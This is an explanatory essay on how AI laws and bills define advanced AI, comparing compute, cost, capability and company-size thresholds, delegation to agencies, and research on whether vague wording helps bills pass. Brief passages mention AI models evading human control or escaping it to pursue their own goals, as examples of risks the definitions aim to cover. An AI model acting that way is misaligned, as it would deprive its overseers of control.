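# How AI bills define advanced AI, and how precise definitions affect their chances of passing

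## What a statutory definition does, and the ways to define advanced AI

Legislators in Europe, the United States and Britain have spent the past several years drafting laws for the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Each law has to specify which systems or companies it applies to, usually in a few lines near the start. Lawyers call these lines a statutory definition, which sets what a term means wherever the law uses it. A law's scope is the set of systems, people or companies that have duties under it.

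Laws and bills use different terms for advanced AI. American state laws use "frontier models" for general-purpose models trained with an enormous amount of computing power. The European Union's AI Act has a similar category, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Some newer bills concern "superintelligence", roughly AI that exceeds human ability across most domains. Drafters have defined these terms by the computing power used to train a model, its cost, the size of the company, what the model can do and the harm it might cause.

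These choices are political as well as technical. A company that can't tell whether a definition covers it has much more reason to fight the bill than one that plainly falls outside it. A precise definition may therefore help a bill pass, though some precise bills have failed and some vague ones have become law.

### How the parts of a bill fit together

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024), an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI, compares legal drafting to a simple code in which a short term stands for a much longer phrase listed elsewhere. Anyone who gives such a term its everyday meaning will misread the law.

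A hypothetical bill might have five clauses. The first defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The second defines a large developer as a company that has trained a frontier model and earns more than $500 million a year. The third requires every large developer to publish a safety plan. The fourth exempts universities, and the fifth sets a fine of up to $1 million per violation.

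Lowering the number to 10^25 would make more companies write a safety plan or risk a penalty, even though the duty, the exemption and the fine would stay the same. If the number stayed the same but the "and" in the second definition became an "or", the bill would cover every company in the country with half a billion dollars in revenue, including those that have nothing to do with AI.

Exemptions can also sit inside a definition, where they are easier to miss. The EU's definition of a general-purpose model, for instance, excludes models that a developer uses only for research or prototyping before release. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), a handbook for legislative staff from Aspen Digital, argues that companion terms such as "developer", "deployer" and "high-risk system" often affect who must comply more than the definition of AI does. It traces nearly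 all current legal definitions of AI to four sources: a US defense act of 2018, a recommendation by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a 2019 bill in Congress on automated decisions, and the EU AI Act. Drafters often copy from these wholesale, which brings in assumptions from laws with quite different aims.

A bill's scope and its duties can differ in precision, so calling a bill precise is ambiguous unless it is clear which is meant. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares specific rules for AI developers with broad principles, such as a requirement that systems be safe and secure. Rules give developers certainty and cost less to enforce, but they become outdated quickly and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better but leave developers unsure what is required. The chapter recommends starting mostly with principles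 and making them more specific over time. It is about duties, though, and a bill can easily combine a vague duty with a scope defined by exact numbers. Companies then know whether the law applies to them long before they know exactly what it requires.

### Six criteria for a legal definition

*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) proposes six criteria for judging a definition. A definition is over-inclusive if it covers cases that the law's purpose gives no reason to regulate, and under-inclusive if it leaves out cases that the purpose requires it to cover. It is precise if it is clear whether a given case falls under it. It is understandable if it stays close to ordinary usage, so that people without expert knowledge could at least in principle apply it. It is practicable if applying it takes little effort and only the information people typically have. It is flexible if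 it can accommodate technical progress without an amendment.

The six requirements differ in legal weight. An over-inclusive definition conflicts with the EU's principle of proportionality. Precision and understandability rest on the EU's principle of legal certainty and on the American vagueness doctrine. Under that doctrine, a law is void if, in the Supreme Court's words of 1926, "men of common intelligence must necessarily guess at its meaning". Practicability and flexibility are only good legislative practice.

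Schuett then graded existing definitions of "AI" against the criteria, along with definitions based on technique (how developers make the system), application (what people use it for) or capability (what it can do). Schuett concedes that the grades are subjective.

| Does the definition satisfy the criterion? | "AI" as such | Technique | Application | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | No | No | Yes | No |
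| Not under-inclusive | No | No | No | No |
| Precise | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Understandable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Practicable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flexible | Yes | Unknown | Debatable | Yes |

Using the word "AI" to set a law's scope works worst. Definitions based on achieving goals cover game-playing programs that don't need regulation, but miss a self-driving car that fails to spot pedestrians, because the car doesn't achieve its goal. As the second row shows, every approach leaves gaps. Schuett proposes combining elements, as in a law that covers facial recognition systems built with a named technique and used for police purposes. Each added condition makes the scope narrower and its boundary clearer, but also gives developers another way to design a system that falls outside the law.

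### One hundred definitions

*Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Weitzel 2025), a survey in the Wayne Law Review, covers one hundred laws, strategies and agreements from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies. The sample is neither random nor complete. Weitzel found the documents through news reports, tracking services, law-firm alerts, think tanks and country-by-country searches. The search was for adopted texts specifically about AI, but the sample also includes a few bills, such as Canada's C-27. Weitzel coded every word of each definition by hand and grouped the words by theme, so that "learning" and "adapting" count as one element.

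Thirty-two of the hundred documents contain no definition. Of the 68 definitions in the rest, 54 mention autonomy or decision-making, 46 learning, 42 output, 36 some likeness to humans, 33 objectives and 31 inference. Forty-eight call AI a "system", and 48 specify what it runs on, which is nearly always a machine. Only 17 name a particular method, such as neural networks.

Most of these words exclude almost nothing. A mercury thermometer runs on a physical substrate, takes in information about heat and derives a new statement about the world from it, and "inference" can mean no more than that. Weitzel concludes that a quarter of the jurisdictions use definitions that would cover a dollar-store calculator. The section Weitzel cites for this figure contains no tally, so it is safer to treat it as an expert's reading of the wording than as a measurement.

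The word "system" causes a different problem, because none of the surveyed texts defines where a system ends. Suppose an app for hiring outdoor workers counts as high-risk and needs a weather app to work out how many people to hire. It is unclear whether the weather app is then part of a high-risk system, and its makers may never have heard of the hiring app.

Some definitions also exclude the systems that worry legislators most. The OECD's 2019 definition, which several governments copied, covered systems pursuing "human-defined objectives". Weitzel points out that it would exclude a system that escaped human control and pursued its own goals. The OECD later changed the phrase to "explicit or implicit objectives", but Weitzel thinks the gap remains. That seems too harsh, since a court could reasonably treat a goal that a system picked up in training as implicit.

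Weitzel doubts that any universal definition is possible and advises legislators to choose whether to err toward covering too much or too little. A law on autonomous weapons should cover too much, because the danger is that developers will design around it, while a telemarketing law should cover too little, because a few extra sales calls do less damage than imposing compliance costs on every app developer.

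### Seven ways to draw the line

Laws on advanced AI have a narrower task than laws on AI in general because they need to pick out only the few most advanced systems. The sample clauses below paraphrase or adapt real ones. Several come from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (2023) and from two California bills, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and SB 53, which became law in 2025.

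| What the definition turns on | Sample clause: "Covered" means… | Model for the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | a system that learns how to act from reward signals | Schuett |
| Training compute | a model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Executive Order 14110 |
| Training cost | a model whose training compute cost over $100 million at average cloud prices | SB 1047 |
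| Capability | a model that performs highly, or would after easy changes, at tasks that seriously endanger security | Executive Order 14110 |
| Company size | a developer of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million | SB 53 |
| Intended use | a system that police use to identify people from images of their faces | Schuett |
| Outcome | a system whose decisions alter a person's legal rights or affect that person's life as seriously | EU data protection law |

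A definition based on technique is easy to check, since developers know how they built their systems, but technique is a poor measure of power. Developers can use the same method to train a frontier model and a program that plays a simple video game, and the next generation of powerful systems may use a different method.

Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, has become the most popular way to define advanced AI. Capabilities tend to rise with it, and developers can estimate it before training starts, so they know early whether the law will apply. Bullock and colleagues also consider it harder to manipulate than alternatives such as the size of the training data. Schuett did not grade compute, but on Schuett's criteria it would do very well for precision and practicability. It would do badly for flexibility, because developers keep finding ways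 to get the same capabilities from less compute. It also leaves out the computing a model uses while answering, which can add a great deal to its abilities, and it may leave out small models made by distillation, which are trained on the outputs of a larger model.

A cost threshold is easier for legislators to picture than one of 10^26 operations, and it exempts hobbyists and small laboratories. But prices change. Weitzel notes that less than four months after California's legislature sent SB 1047 to the governor, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a model called V3 for about $5.5 million, and the model outperformed several leading ones. Another weakness is that the test depends on the developer's own accounts, and some observers doubted DeepSeek's figure.

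The scope of a definition depends on both its tests and how the drafter joins them. Adding a capability test to a compute threshold with "or" widens the scope, which helps the law cover efficient new models that fall below the threshold. Drafters can also add a cost test with "and", narrowing the scope to avoid burdening cheap models.

A definition based on capability is closer to what legislators fear than one based on compute. Compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and Bullock and colleagues warn that a definition that relies on two proxies can drift away from its purpose. A capability test removes one proxy, but capability is harder to measure. Benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks that researchers use to score models, capture general-purpose systems poorly. They also can't be run on a model that doesn't exist yet, which makes a capability test an awkward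 way to govern training. Schuett's table has a "yes" for the precision of capability definitions, but the examples behind that grade were abilities such as handling physical objects, which a machine either has or lacks, while skill at designing weapons is a matter of degree.

Superintelligence is the hardest kind of AI to define. Schuett expected any definition of AI that surpasses people in every area to be highly vague, and proposed defining narrower abilities that might lead there, such as "an agent's ability to iteratively improve its own performance". Even that would cover a spam filter that learns from its mistakes. OpenAI instead compares AI with humans, defining artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Weitzel observes that machines had taken over most of the valuable work of 1700 by 1901, so general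 AI would already have existed by then under this definition. Weitzel concedes that the word "autonomous" is an obvious objection to this argument. Weitzel still thinks human ability is useful as a minimum threshold, because a clause that covers anything at or above human level would include any superhuman system.

Bullock and colleagues also suggest a definition based on how well regulators understand a model. American chemicals law treats a substance as new if it is not on a list that the Environmental Protection Agency keeps. A law could similarly treat each AI model as "frontier" until regulators understand it, though someone would have to decide when they understood it well enough.

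A bill can set its scope by company size, with almost no reference to the model itself. Revenue is easy to check because it appears in audited accounts, and a high threshold reassures startups, which may otherwise oppose the bill. The EU's Digital Services Act sets a similar threshold for online platforms, at 45 million monthly users. The drawback is that a small company can build a dangerous model, which this kind of definition would miss.

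Definitions based on intended use or outcome suit laws about particular harms. A legislature worried about biased policing, for example, can define the systems it covers by their use in policing. Intended use is a poor way to define general-purpose models, because they have no single use and their developers cannot foresee most of the uses people will find. An outcome test may not need to mention AI at all, and Adams and colleagues recommend leaving it out wherever a law's aim does not depend on the technology. Discrimination and unsafe products, for instance, were problems long before AI. An outcome test is less suited to preventing catastrophes, because a developer may learn that the law applied only after the harm has happened.

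### Counting to 10^26

Since so many bills use training compute, it helps to know how to estimate it. The European Commission describes it as proportional to the number of a model's parameters multiplied by the number of training examples. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. For language models, engineers count the training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a common rule of thumb supplies the missing constant:

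training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterward takes about four more. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count.

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13), or 9.6 × 10^25, operations. That is far above the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 but just under a threshold of 10^26. The model would reach 10^26 at about 41.7 trillion tokens, so under a law that uses the higher threshold, some 4 percent more text is enough to turn an unregulated model into a regulated one. Its behavior need not change noticeably at that point. SB 53 also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning,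 the further rounds of training that adapt a finished model, so the 40-trillion-token model could also reach 10^26 through only 4 × 10^24 operations of such training.

The 10^26 figure comes from Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on October 30, 2023. The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" in two ways. The first definition described a model with tens of billions of parameters and high performance at dangerous tasks, such as helping non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, finding software flaws for cyberattacks, or evading human control. It covered such models even if they had safeguards against misuse. The second definition applied for reporting purposes until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical conditions. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences.

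According to Bullock and colleagues, the most capable models of the time had used 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer. The threshold was therefore just above every existing general-purpose model, which fitted the idea of a frontier. Adams and colleagues report that industry found the definition manageable, though companies worried about how much sensitive information they would have to disclose. Civil-rights and labor groups complained that it focused on national security and left out surveillance and discrimination.

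President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. SB 1047 had already used the order's number, and SB 53 used it again eight months after the revocation.

### Who keeps the definition up to date

A number in a statute can become outdated, and changing it requires passing another bill. Legislatures usually address this by delegating to an agency the power to set or update the definition. Agencies have more technical staff than Congress and can act faster. But a federal agency normally has to publish its proposal, take comments and answer them, which Bullock and colleagues say takes several months to several years, and White House review can add months more. Congress can write a shorter process into the law.

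Frequent updating does not guarantee a good result either. In the 1990s, American export controls defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary commercial machines soon passed that threshold. The Clinton administration raised it repeatedly, until the measure itself became obsolete and the controls were ineffective at best for several years.

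The courts have also made delegation riskier. In *Loper Bright* (2024) the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Under the old practice, a court upheld a 2010 Energy Department rule that "small electric motor" included motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers had sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower was not small, but the court found the statute ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable. Today a court would decide for itself which reading was better.

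An agency can still define a statutory term if Congress expressly gives it that power, as Bullock and colleagues explain. Only implied permission has become uncertain, so Adams and colleagues overstate the change when they say Congress can no longer delegate definitions to agencies. A separate rule, the major questions doctrine, requires clear authorization for agency action of great economic or political significance. It could stop an agency that has permission to adjust a compute threshold from replacing it with a capability test. A federal bill with an adaptable definition therefore has to specify who may change the definition and how far. That provision may lose votes, because legislators would be approving a scope they cannot yet know.

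SB 53 takes a middle course, in which a state department reviews the definitions every year and recommends changes that take effect only if the legislature enacts them. Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 delegates much more. Under the text in the Federal Register, the director of the National Security Agency determines the threshold for a "covered frontier model" after consulting other officials, and developers can ask the government whether a model they are building meets it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the test concerns a model's cyber capabilities and relies on classified benchmarks, and the definition is due by August 1, 2026. The order can use a secret test because the framework it sets up for developers is voluntary. A law that fined companies for failing a test they could not read would be hard to defend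 under the vagueness doctrine.

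## What research says about vague wording and the votes for a bill

Predictions conflict on whether a vague definition raises or lowers a bill's chance of winning the votes it needs and surviving a possible veto.

One prediction is that vague wording wins votes. Suppose legislators agree that a bill should cover "powerful" AI models but disagree about whether a start-up's model can be powerful. If the bill leaves the word undefined, each side can vote for it in the hope of getting the reading it prefers, and the dispute moves to an agency or a court. The other prediction is that vague wording loses votes, because each side fears the worst reading. A legislator who wants to protect start-ups will assume that "powerful" covers their models, while one who worries about small but dangerous models will assume that it leaves those out.

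*Statutes with Multiple Personality Disorders* (Grundfest and Pritchard, 2002) offers a theory of how legislators use deliberate ambiguity to win votes. A vague clause works best as a compromise when it can plausibly be read in several inconsistent ways, because legislators on opposite sides can then all claim to have won. Those claims stay credible only while courts keep disagreeing. If judges could reliably find a single meaning in any text, legislators would know in advance which side a clause favored, and the other side would have no reason to accept it. Legislators therefore have an incentive to write clauses whose meaning judges can't easily settle. Some judges may not mind, because unclear laws give them more discretion.

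The Congressional Research Service (2018) lists compromise as only one possible cause of vague wording. Legislators may also write in general terms to cover situations they can't foresee, or because they want the agency that enforces the law to work out what it means.

Legislators bear only part of the burden of unclear laws, and much of the rest falls on courts, litigants and private companies. Robinson (2013), in *Deferring to Congressional Interpretations of Ambiguous Statutory Provisions*, calls this a market failure. It would make vague wording an easy way for legislators to gain votes. But companies that expect to bear the burden can lobby before the vote, and a few large AI developers are much better placed to do so than thousands of scattered future litigants.

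### Counting votes in an invented legislature

In a hypothetical legislature of 100 members, 38 back any version of an AI safety bill and 30 oppose every version. Another 20 will vote for it only if it exempts start-ups, and the remaining 12 only if it covers small models that pose serious risks, including those start-ups build. The sponsor can write a precise text that satisfies one of these two groups, or a vague text that leaves the question to an agency. In the table, a group "trusts" the agency if it expects the agency to choose the reading the group wants.

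| Text of the bill | Votes in favor |
|---|---|
| Precise, exempts start-ups | 38 + 20 = 58 |
| Precise, covers small risky models | 38 + 12 = 50 |
| Vague, both groups trust the agency | 38 + 20 + 12 = 70 |
| Vague, only the start-up group trusts it | 38 + 20 = 58 |
| Vague, only the small-model group trusts it | 38 + 12 = 50 |
| Vague, neither group trusts it | 38 |

Vague wording is most useful when no precise version of a bill has enough support. If the bill needs 51 votes, the sponsor has no reason to be vague, because exempting start-ups guarantees 58 votes, whereas a vague text might get only 50 or 38. But most bills in the US Senate need 60 votes to end debate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Both precise versions would fall short of either threshold, so only the vague text would have a chance.

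The two groups' hopes conflict, so it may seem odd that both could trust the same agency. Neither has to be certain, though. Let p be the chance that the agency will exempt start-ups. Suppose the start-up group joins if p is at least a, and the small-model group joins if the chance of the opposite reading, 1 − p, is at least b. If the two groups agree on the value of p, both join only when

a ≤ p ≤ 1 − b,

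which is possible only if a + b is at most 1. If each group will settle for a 40 percent chance of getting its way, any shared estimate between 40 and 60 percent brings in all 70 votes. If each insists on 60 percent, no shared estimate will do. The vague text can then get 70 votes only if the groups disagree about the agency, for example because the start-up group puts p at 70 percent and the small-model group puts it at 30.

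### The "strong inference" clause

Grundfest and Pritchard chose to study the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, which made it harder for investors to sue companies for fraud. They chose it because it has a deliberately ambiguous clause that many trial judges had interpreted before any higher court told them what it meant. The clause requires investors to state facts "giving rise to a strong inference" that the defendant had the required state of mind, which in these cases means at least recklessness. The act does not define "strong".

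The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court based in New York, already had a similar test. It let investors proceed if they stated specific facts showing that the defendants had both a motive and an opportunity to commit fraud. Lawyers generally considered this the strictest test in the country. The Senate adopted an amendment from Senator Arlen Specter that tied the clause to the Second Circuit's case law, but negotiators from the two chambers deleted it and wrote in the report accompanying the final text that they wanted a tougher test. According to *What Counts as Fraud* (Pritchard and Sale, 2005), Congress left the clause "purposefully vague" because it could not agree on more definite wording.

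President Bill Clinton vetoed the bill on December 19, 1995. In his *Message to the House of Representatives* (1995), Clinton accepted the Second Circuit's test but objected that the negotiators meant to go so far beyond it that even badly wronged investors might lose before they could prove their case. He offered to sign the bill if Congress restored the Specter amendment and made two other changes. Congress overrode the veto, with the Senate voting 68 to 30 on December 22 (Voteview, *104th Congress > Senate > Vote 612*). With 98 senators voting, the override needed 66 votes, so it would have failed if three supporters had switched their votes.

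The episode fits both predictions. More than two-thirds of Congress kept supporting a bill that contained the vague clause, but the clause also helped lose the support of President Clinton, who focused on its harshest reading. The episode is weaker evidence than it looks, because the negotiators' report had removed much of the ambiguity, so Clinton was objecting partly to what the negotiators said they intended rather than to vagueness. He also disliked other parts of the bill. And nobody knows how many members of Congress would have stopped supporting the bill if it had included the Specter amendment. With Clinton's signature, that version would not have needed a two-thirds majority.

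The clause remained ambiguous for years. Perino (2006), in *Law, Ideology, and Strategy in Judicial Decision Making*, collected 268 rulings from 1996 to mid-2004 by trial judges whose own appeals court had not yet interpreted it. The judge adopted the Second Circuit's test in 101 rulings, a much stricter test from a case against the company Silicon Graphics in 17, and a position in between in 64. In the other 86, the judge avoided the question by finding that the investors would win or lose that stage under any test. By 2006, eight of the 11 appeals courts that had considered the clause had chosen the intermediate reading, which neither camp had started with.

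A legislator could hardly have predicted this from the judges' politics. In a sample of 167 rulings, Grundfest and Pritchard found that judges appointed by Presidents Nixon, Ford and Carter, two Republicans and a Democrat, were more likely than others to favor investors. Perino found that liberal judges under conservative appeals courts, and conservative judges under liberal ones, were especially likely to choose the intermediate reading. Perino argues that they were trying to avoid being overruled.

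The choice of reading had practical effects. Pritchard and Sale found that judges in the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and had become the strictest, dismissed a significantly higher share of cases than judges in the Second Circuit, by then the most lenient. A similarly vague definition in a federal AI law could leave a developer covered in New York but not in California until the Supreme Court settled its meaning.

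Congress tried to clarify the 1995 clause in 1998. To get White House approval for another securities law, it stated in that law's legislative history that the clause was meant to match the Second Circuit's test. Many judges gave the statement little weight because Congress made it after the clause had passed.

### What congressional staff report

Elected members seldom write the text of bills, so two research teams interviewed the people who do. For *The Politics of Legislative Drafting*, Nourse and Schacter (2002) interviewed 16 lawyers on the staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee and two from the Senate's professional drafting office. Staff members valued clear text but said that deadlines and compromise made ambiguity inevitable. Lobbyists wrote some of the wording, and some was written at the last minute on the Senate floor. Nourse and Schacter conclude that legislators care more about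 acting and reaching agreement than about the clarity that courts prize.

Eighteen people is a small sample, and the committee is unusual because nearly all its staff are lawyers known for skilled drafting. Their skill arguably makes the result more striking, since other committees probably find it even harder to write clearly.

Gluck and Bressman (2013), in *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside*, conducted a much larger survey. In 2011 and 2012 they asked 137 congressional staff members the same 171 questions, including some about why laws end up ambiguous. The staff members were split about equally between the two parties and the two chambers.

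| Reason for ambiguity | Share of staff who reported it |
|---|---|
| Need for consensus | 99% |
| Complexity of the issue | 93% |
| Lack of time | 92% |
| Wish to leave the decision to an agency | 91% |
| Not knowing the best answer | 77% |

The top row is the best evidence in these studies that vague wording helps legislators agree. But respondents could give several reasons, so the figures measure how widely staff recognize each one. They don't measure how often each reason produces a vague clause, or how many votes such a clause gains or loses.

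Other answers fit the prediction that vagueness loses votes. Ninety-nine percent of respondents thought drafters intend agencies to settle the details of implementation, but only 28 percent thought drafters intend them to settle major policy questions. "The political sensitivity of an issue drives the legislative branch to more specificity," one respondent said. Another thought drafters could be less precise where there was more consensus, which is nearly the reverse of the theory of deliberate ambiguity. Trust in the agency also mattered. One respondent recalled that drafters wrote a 2008 law on product safety in great detail because the agency in charge had known problems.

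The definition in an AI bill can raise both political and technical questions. Many legislators will want to decide for themselves whether to exempt start-ups, because that is a political choice. Reviewing whether 10^26 operations is still the right threshold after three years looks more like the technical detail that they are happy to leave to an agency.

In a second article from the same survey, published in 2014, Gluck and Bressman report that the organization of Congress shapes the text of laws more than the courts' rules of interpretation do. Several committees may write different parts of one bill, and nonpartisan professionals are central to drafting the wording. A definition can therefore end up unclear because of how Congress divides the work, without anyone planning it.

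### When legislatures write detailed laws

Political scientists have also studied when legislatures write detailed laws. In *Deliberate Discretion?* (2002), Huber and Shipan compared laws on the same subject, because a tax law and a parks law would differ in detail whatever the politics. For American states, they used laws on managed care under Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. They measured detail by length, reasoning that a longer law usually leaves the agency less discretion. One of the four factors in their theory is conflict between the legislature and the agency, because legislators who expect an agency to pursue different goals have more reason to spell out what it must do. Another is conflict between the legislature's two chambers, which have to agree on any detail they add.

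The length of a definition is a poor measure of its precision. A compute threshold takes a dozen words and leaves an agency almost no discretion, while a page-long description of dangerous capabilities may leave it a lot.

Later researchers have tried to measure discretion more directly. *Measuring Discretion and Delegation in Legislative Texts* presents software that analyzes the grammar of each sentence in a law to identify who must or may do what. When applied to US state laws, it showed that legislatures wrote in more detail after reforms that made agencies more independent. This supports the idea that legislators are more specific when they have less control over those who carry out the law. The same method showed that legislatures delegated more to governors when one party controlled both branches. Public attention may also matter. In a 2013 conference paper, Lavertu found that Gallup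 polling on the country's most important problems was a far better predictor of how much Congress delegated than divided government was.

These studies explain the content of enacted laws. They do not measure whether more detail made a bill likelier to pass, which would require data on failed bills, including any that failed in committee because of vague wording. A direct test would compare similar bills that differed mainly in clarity, or count votes before and after an amendment that changed only the clarity of a definition. Without such a comparison, the research gives good reasons to expect either effect but no estimate of which is larger.

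### How *Loper Bright* changes the bet

In the invented legislature, members' votes for a vague bill depended on how much they trusted the agency that would interpret it. For 40 years, federal courts gave agencies that role by deferring to their reasonable readings of ambiguous laws. This rule, named after the 1984 Supreme Court case *Chevron*, ended with *Loper Bright*. The Congressional Research Service notes in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* that the rule rested partly on the assumption that when a law was ambiguous, Congress had delegated the question to the agency.

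Among staff in Gluck and Bressman's survey, 82 percent recognized *Chevron* by name, and 58 percent took the rule into account when drafting. Thirty-two respondents said it made them write more specifically, because they wanted to control what an agency did. Only nine made comments suggesting that it reassured them when they could not get clearer text. Still, 45 percent agreed that deference lets drafters leave terms ambiguous, though some of them added that *Chevron* itself was not the reason for doing so.

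The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* by six votes to three, according to ELR's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now find what the opinion calls the "best reading" of a law. *US Supreme Court Overturns Chevron Deference*, by the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, contrasts this with the old standard, under which an agency's reading could prevail just by being reasonable. An agency can still try to persuade judges.

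After *Loper Bright*, the effect of a vague clause in a federal bill depends more on the courts and less on an agency. Legislators have some influence over agencies, since they can question officials and cut budgets, but much less over judges. The ruling's effect on support for a vague bill therefore depends on whom each group of legislators trusts. Suppose the 12 members who wanted to cover small models had supported the vague text because they trusted the agency's safety experts. If they don't trust judges in the same way, they will withdraw, and support will fall from 70 to 58. But if the 20 members who wanted to protect start-ups had stayed away because they feared those same experts, some of them might now join.

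The end of *Chevron* also makes the interpretation of a vague definition harder to change. Under *Chevron*, a new president's appointees could often replace one reasonable reading with another, so the losing side could hope to win after the next election. Once a high court has settled on the best reading, the losing side usually needs a new law. That should make cautious legislators more eager to have the definition spelled out before they vote.

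Still, *Loper Bright* probably won't end vague drafting, because legislators still need consensus, face a complex subject and lack time. They can also still expressly delegate decisions to an agency, although they then have to vote openly on who decides. The ruling concerns federal courts and federal agencies, so it does not directly affect state courts interpreting California or New York laws, or courts in Europe or Britain.

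### What to look for in the AI bills

If vague wording wins votes, supporters of the same bill should give conflicting accounts of what it covers, and an amendment that settles the scope should lose some of their votes. Vague bills should also do best when no precise version could attract enough votes to pass.

If vague wording loses votes, we should expect opponents to keep citing the broadest possible reading, as Clinton did with the strictest one in 1995. We should also expect sponsors to respond with numbers and exemptions, and some opponents to then drop their objections. Legislators should demand exact wording most strongly where they distrust whoever will interpret the law.

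An amendment often changes both how clear a bill is and whom it covers, which makes it hard to tell which change affected the votes. The two precise texts in the invented legislature are equally clear, yet one gets eight more votes because it exempts start-ups. A real bill might be amended so that only companies with more than $500 million in revenue have to comply. Small companies might then stop opposing it because the definition is clearer, or simply because it no longer covers them. The most informative amendments make a definition clearer without making it narrower, because any votes they win are more likely to be due to precision.

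## The EU AI Act: from a list of techniques to a compute threshold

Two definitions in the EU's AI Act changed a great deal during three years of negotiation. The definition of "AI system" determines which software the law can apply to. "General-purpose AI model with systemic risk" covers the few most advanced models, whose developers must assess and reduce serious risks.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, writes the first draft of an EU law. The Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, and the elected European Parliament each prepare an amended version. Negotiators then settle on one text, which both the Council and Parliament must approve. A definition therefore has to satisfy several majorities, and negotiators can make concessions on it in exchange for changes elsewhere in the bill.

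### The annex of techniques

The Commission's April 2021 draft defined an AI system as software that was developed with at least one technique listed in Annex I and could generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, for objectives that humans had set. The annex listed three groups of techniques: machine learning; logic- and knowledge-based approaches; and statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimization methods. The Commission could amend the list without a new law.

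A developer could easily check this definition, but its breadth was a problem. Statisticians had used many of the listed methods for decades without calling them AI. *Everything is an AI Technique* (2021), a post on the blog Minimize Regret, concluded that the list included everything, and welcomed it for that reason. Stanford HAI's policy brief *The European Commission's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) reported concerns that the definition was too broad and might also contain loopholes. A fixed list can have both problems, because it can cover ordinary statistics and still miss techniques invented later.

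Member governments worried mainly that the definition was too broad. ETCentric's *European Council Weighs in on the Artificial Intelligence Act* quotes a report by the news site Euractiv that they feared the law would cover traditional software. After 18 countries sent written comments, they first responded with a compromise text, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). It kept the annex but also required a system to work out how to achieve its objectives by "learning, reasoning or modelling".

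A year later the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) went further by deleting the annex, along with the Commission's power to amend it, and limiting the definition to systems that use machine learning or logic- and knowledge-based approaches. The Commission could still specify the technical details of those approaches, but only through a procedure that gives member governments a vote. The governments' ambassadors backed the text unanimously on November 18, 2022, and ministers adopted it on December 6.

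That unanimity is weak evidence that the narrower definition won votes. The same text also excluded military and national security uses, removed three law-enforcement and border-control uses from the high-risk list, and exempted systems whose output is "purely accessory" to a decision. A government worried about restrictions on its police could have had reasons to support the text regardless of the definition.

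In June 2023, the European Parliament dropped the list of techniques from the definition and instead described a machine-based system that operates with varying levels of autonomy and generates outputs for explicit or implicit objectives. As National Law Review's *European Parliament Agrees on Position on the AI Act* explains, this brought the definition into line with the OECD's, which some American bills also borrow. Parliament said in a recital (an explanatory paragraph that precedes an EU law's articles) that it wanted legal certainty, harmonization with the work of international organizations and "wide acceptance".

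Article 3(1) of the final law keeps most of Parliament's wording but, like the Council's text, requires inference. An AI system must infer from its input how to generate outputs. The result is close to the OECD's revised definition of November 2023.

### One spreadsheet under each definition

A small example shows how much these changes mattered. The owner of an ice cream stand records sales on three days: 82 cones at 20 degrees Celsius, 96 at 25 degrees and 122 at 30 degrees. The owner then asks a spreadsheet to fit a straight line to the data, which statisticians call linear regression. The averages are 25 degrees and 100 cones, and the slope of the best line is

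[(−5)(−18) + (0)(−4) + (5)(22)] ÷ [25 + 0 + 25] = 200 ÷ 50 = 4 cones per degree.

For a day at 28 degrees, the spreadsheet forecasts 100 + 4 × 3 = 112 cones. The program calculated the 4 from the data, much as training calculates a language model's parameters, though here there are only two numbers to find.

| Version | What makes software an AI system | Does it cover the spreadsheet forecast? |
|---|---|---|
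| Commission, 2021 | Uses a technique listed in Annex I | Yes, as a statistical approach |
| Council, 2021 | Also works out how to achieve its objectives by learning, reasoning or modelling | Probably, since fitting a line is modelling |
| Council, 2022 | Infers how to achieve objectives through machine learning or logic- and knowledge-based approaches | Probably, judging by the recitals |
| Parliament, 2023 | Operates with some autonomy and generates outputs for explicit or implicit objectives | Unclear |
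| Final Article 3(1), 2024 | Infers from its input how to generate outputs | Arguably yes |
| Commission guidelines, 2025 | Final wording, with exclusions for simple methods | Probably not |

The Council's 2022 text narrowed the definition less than its supporters suggested. Its recitals list examples of machine learning that include Bayesian estimation, search and optimization methods, and logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome and is closely related to the ice cream calculation. Most of the techniques in the third group of the deleted annex had moved into this explanation of machine learning.

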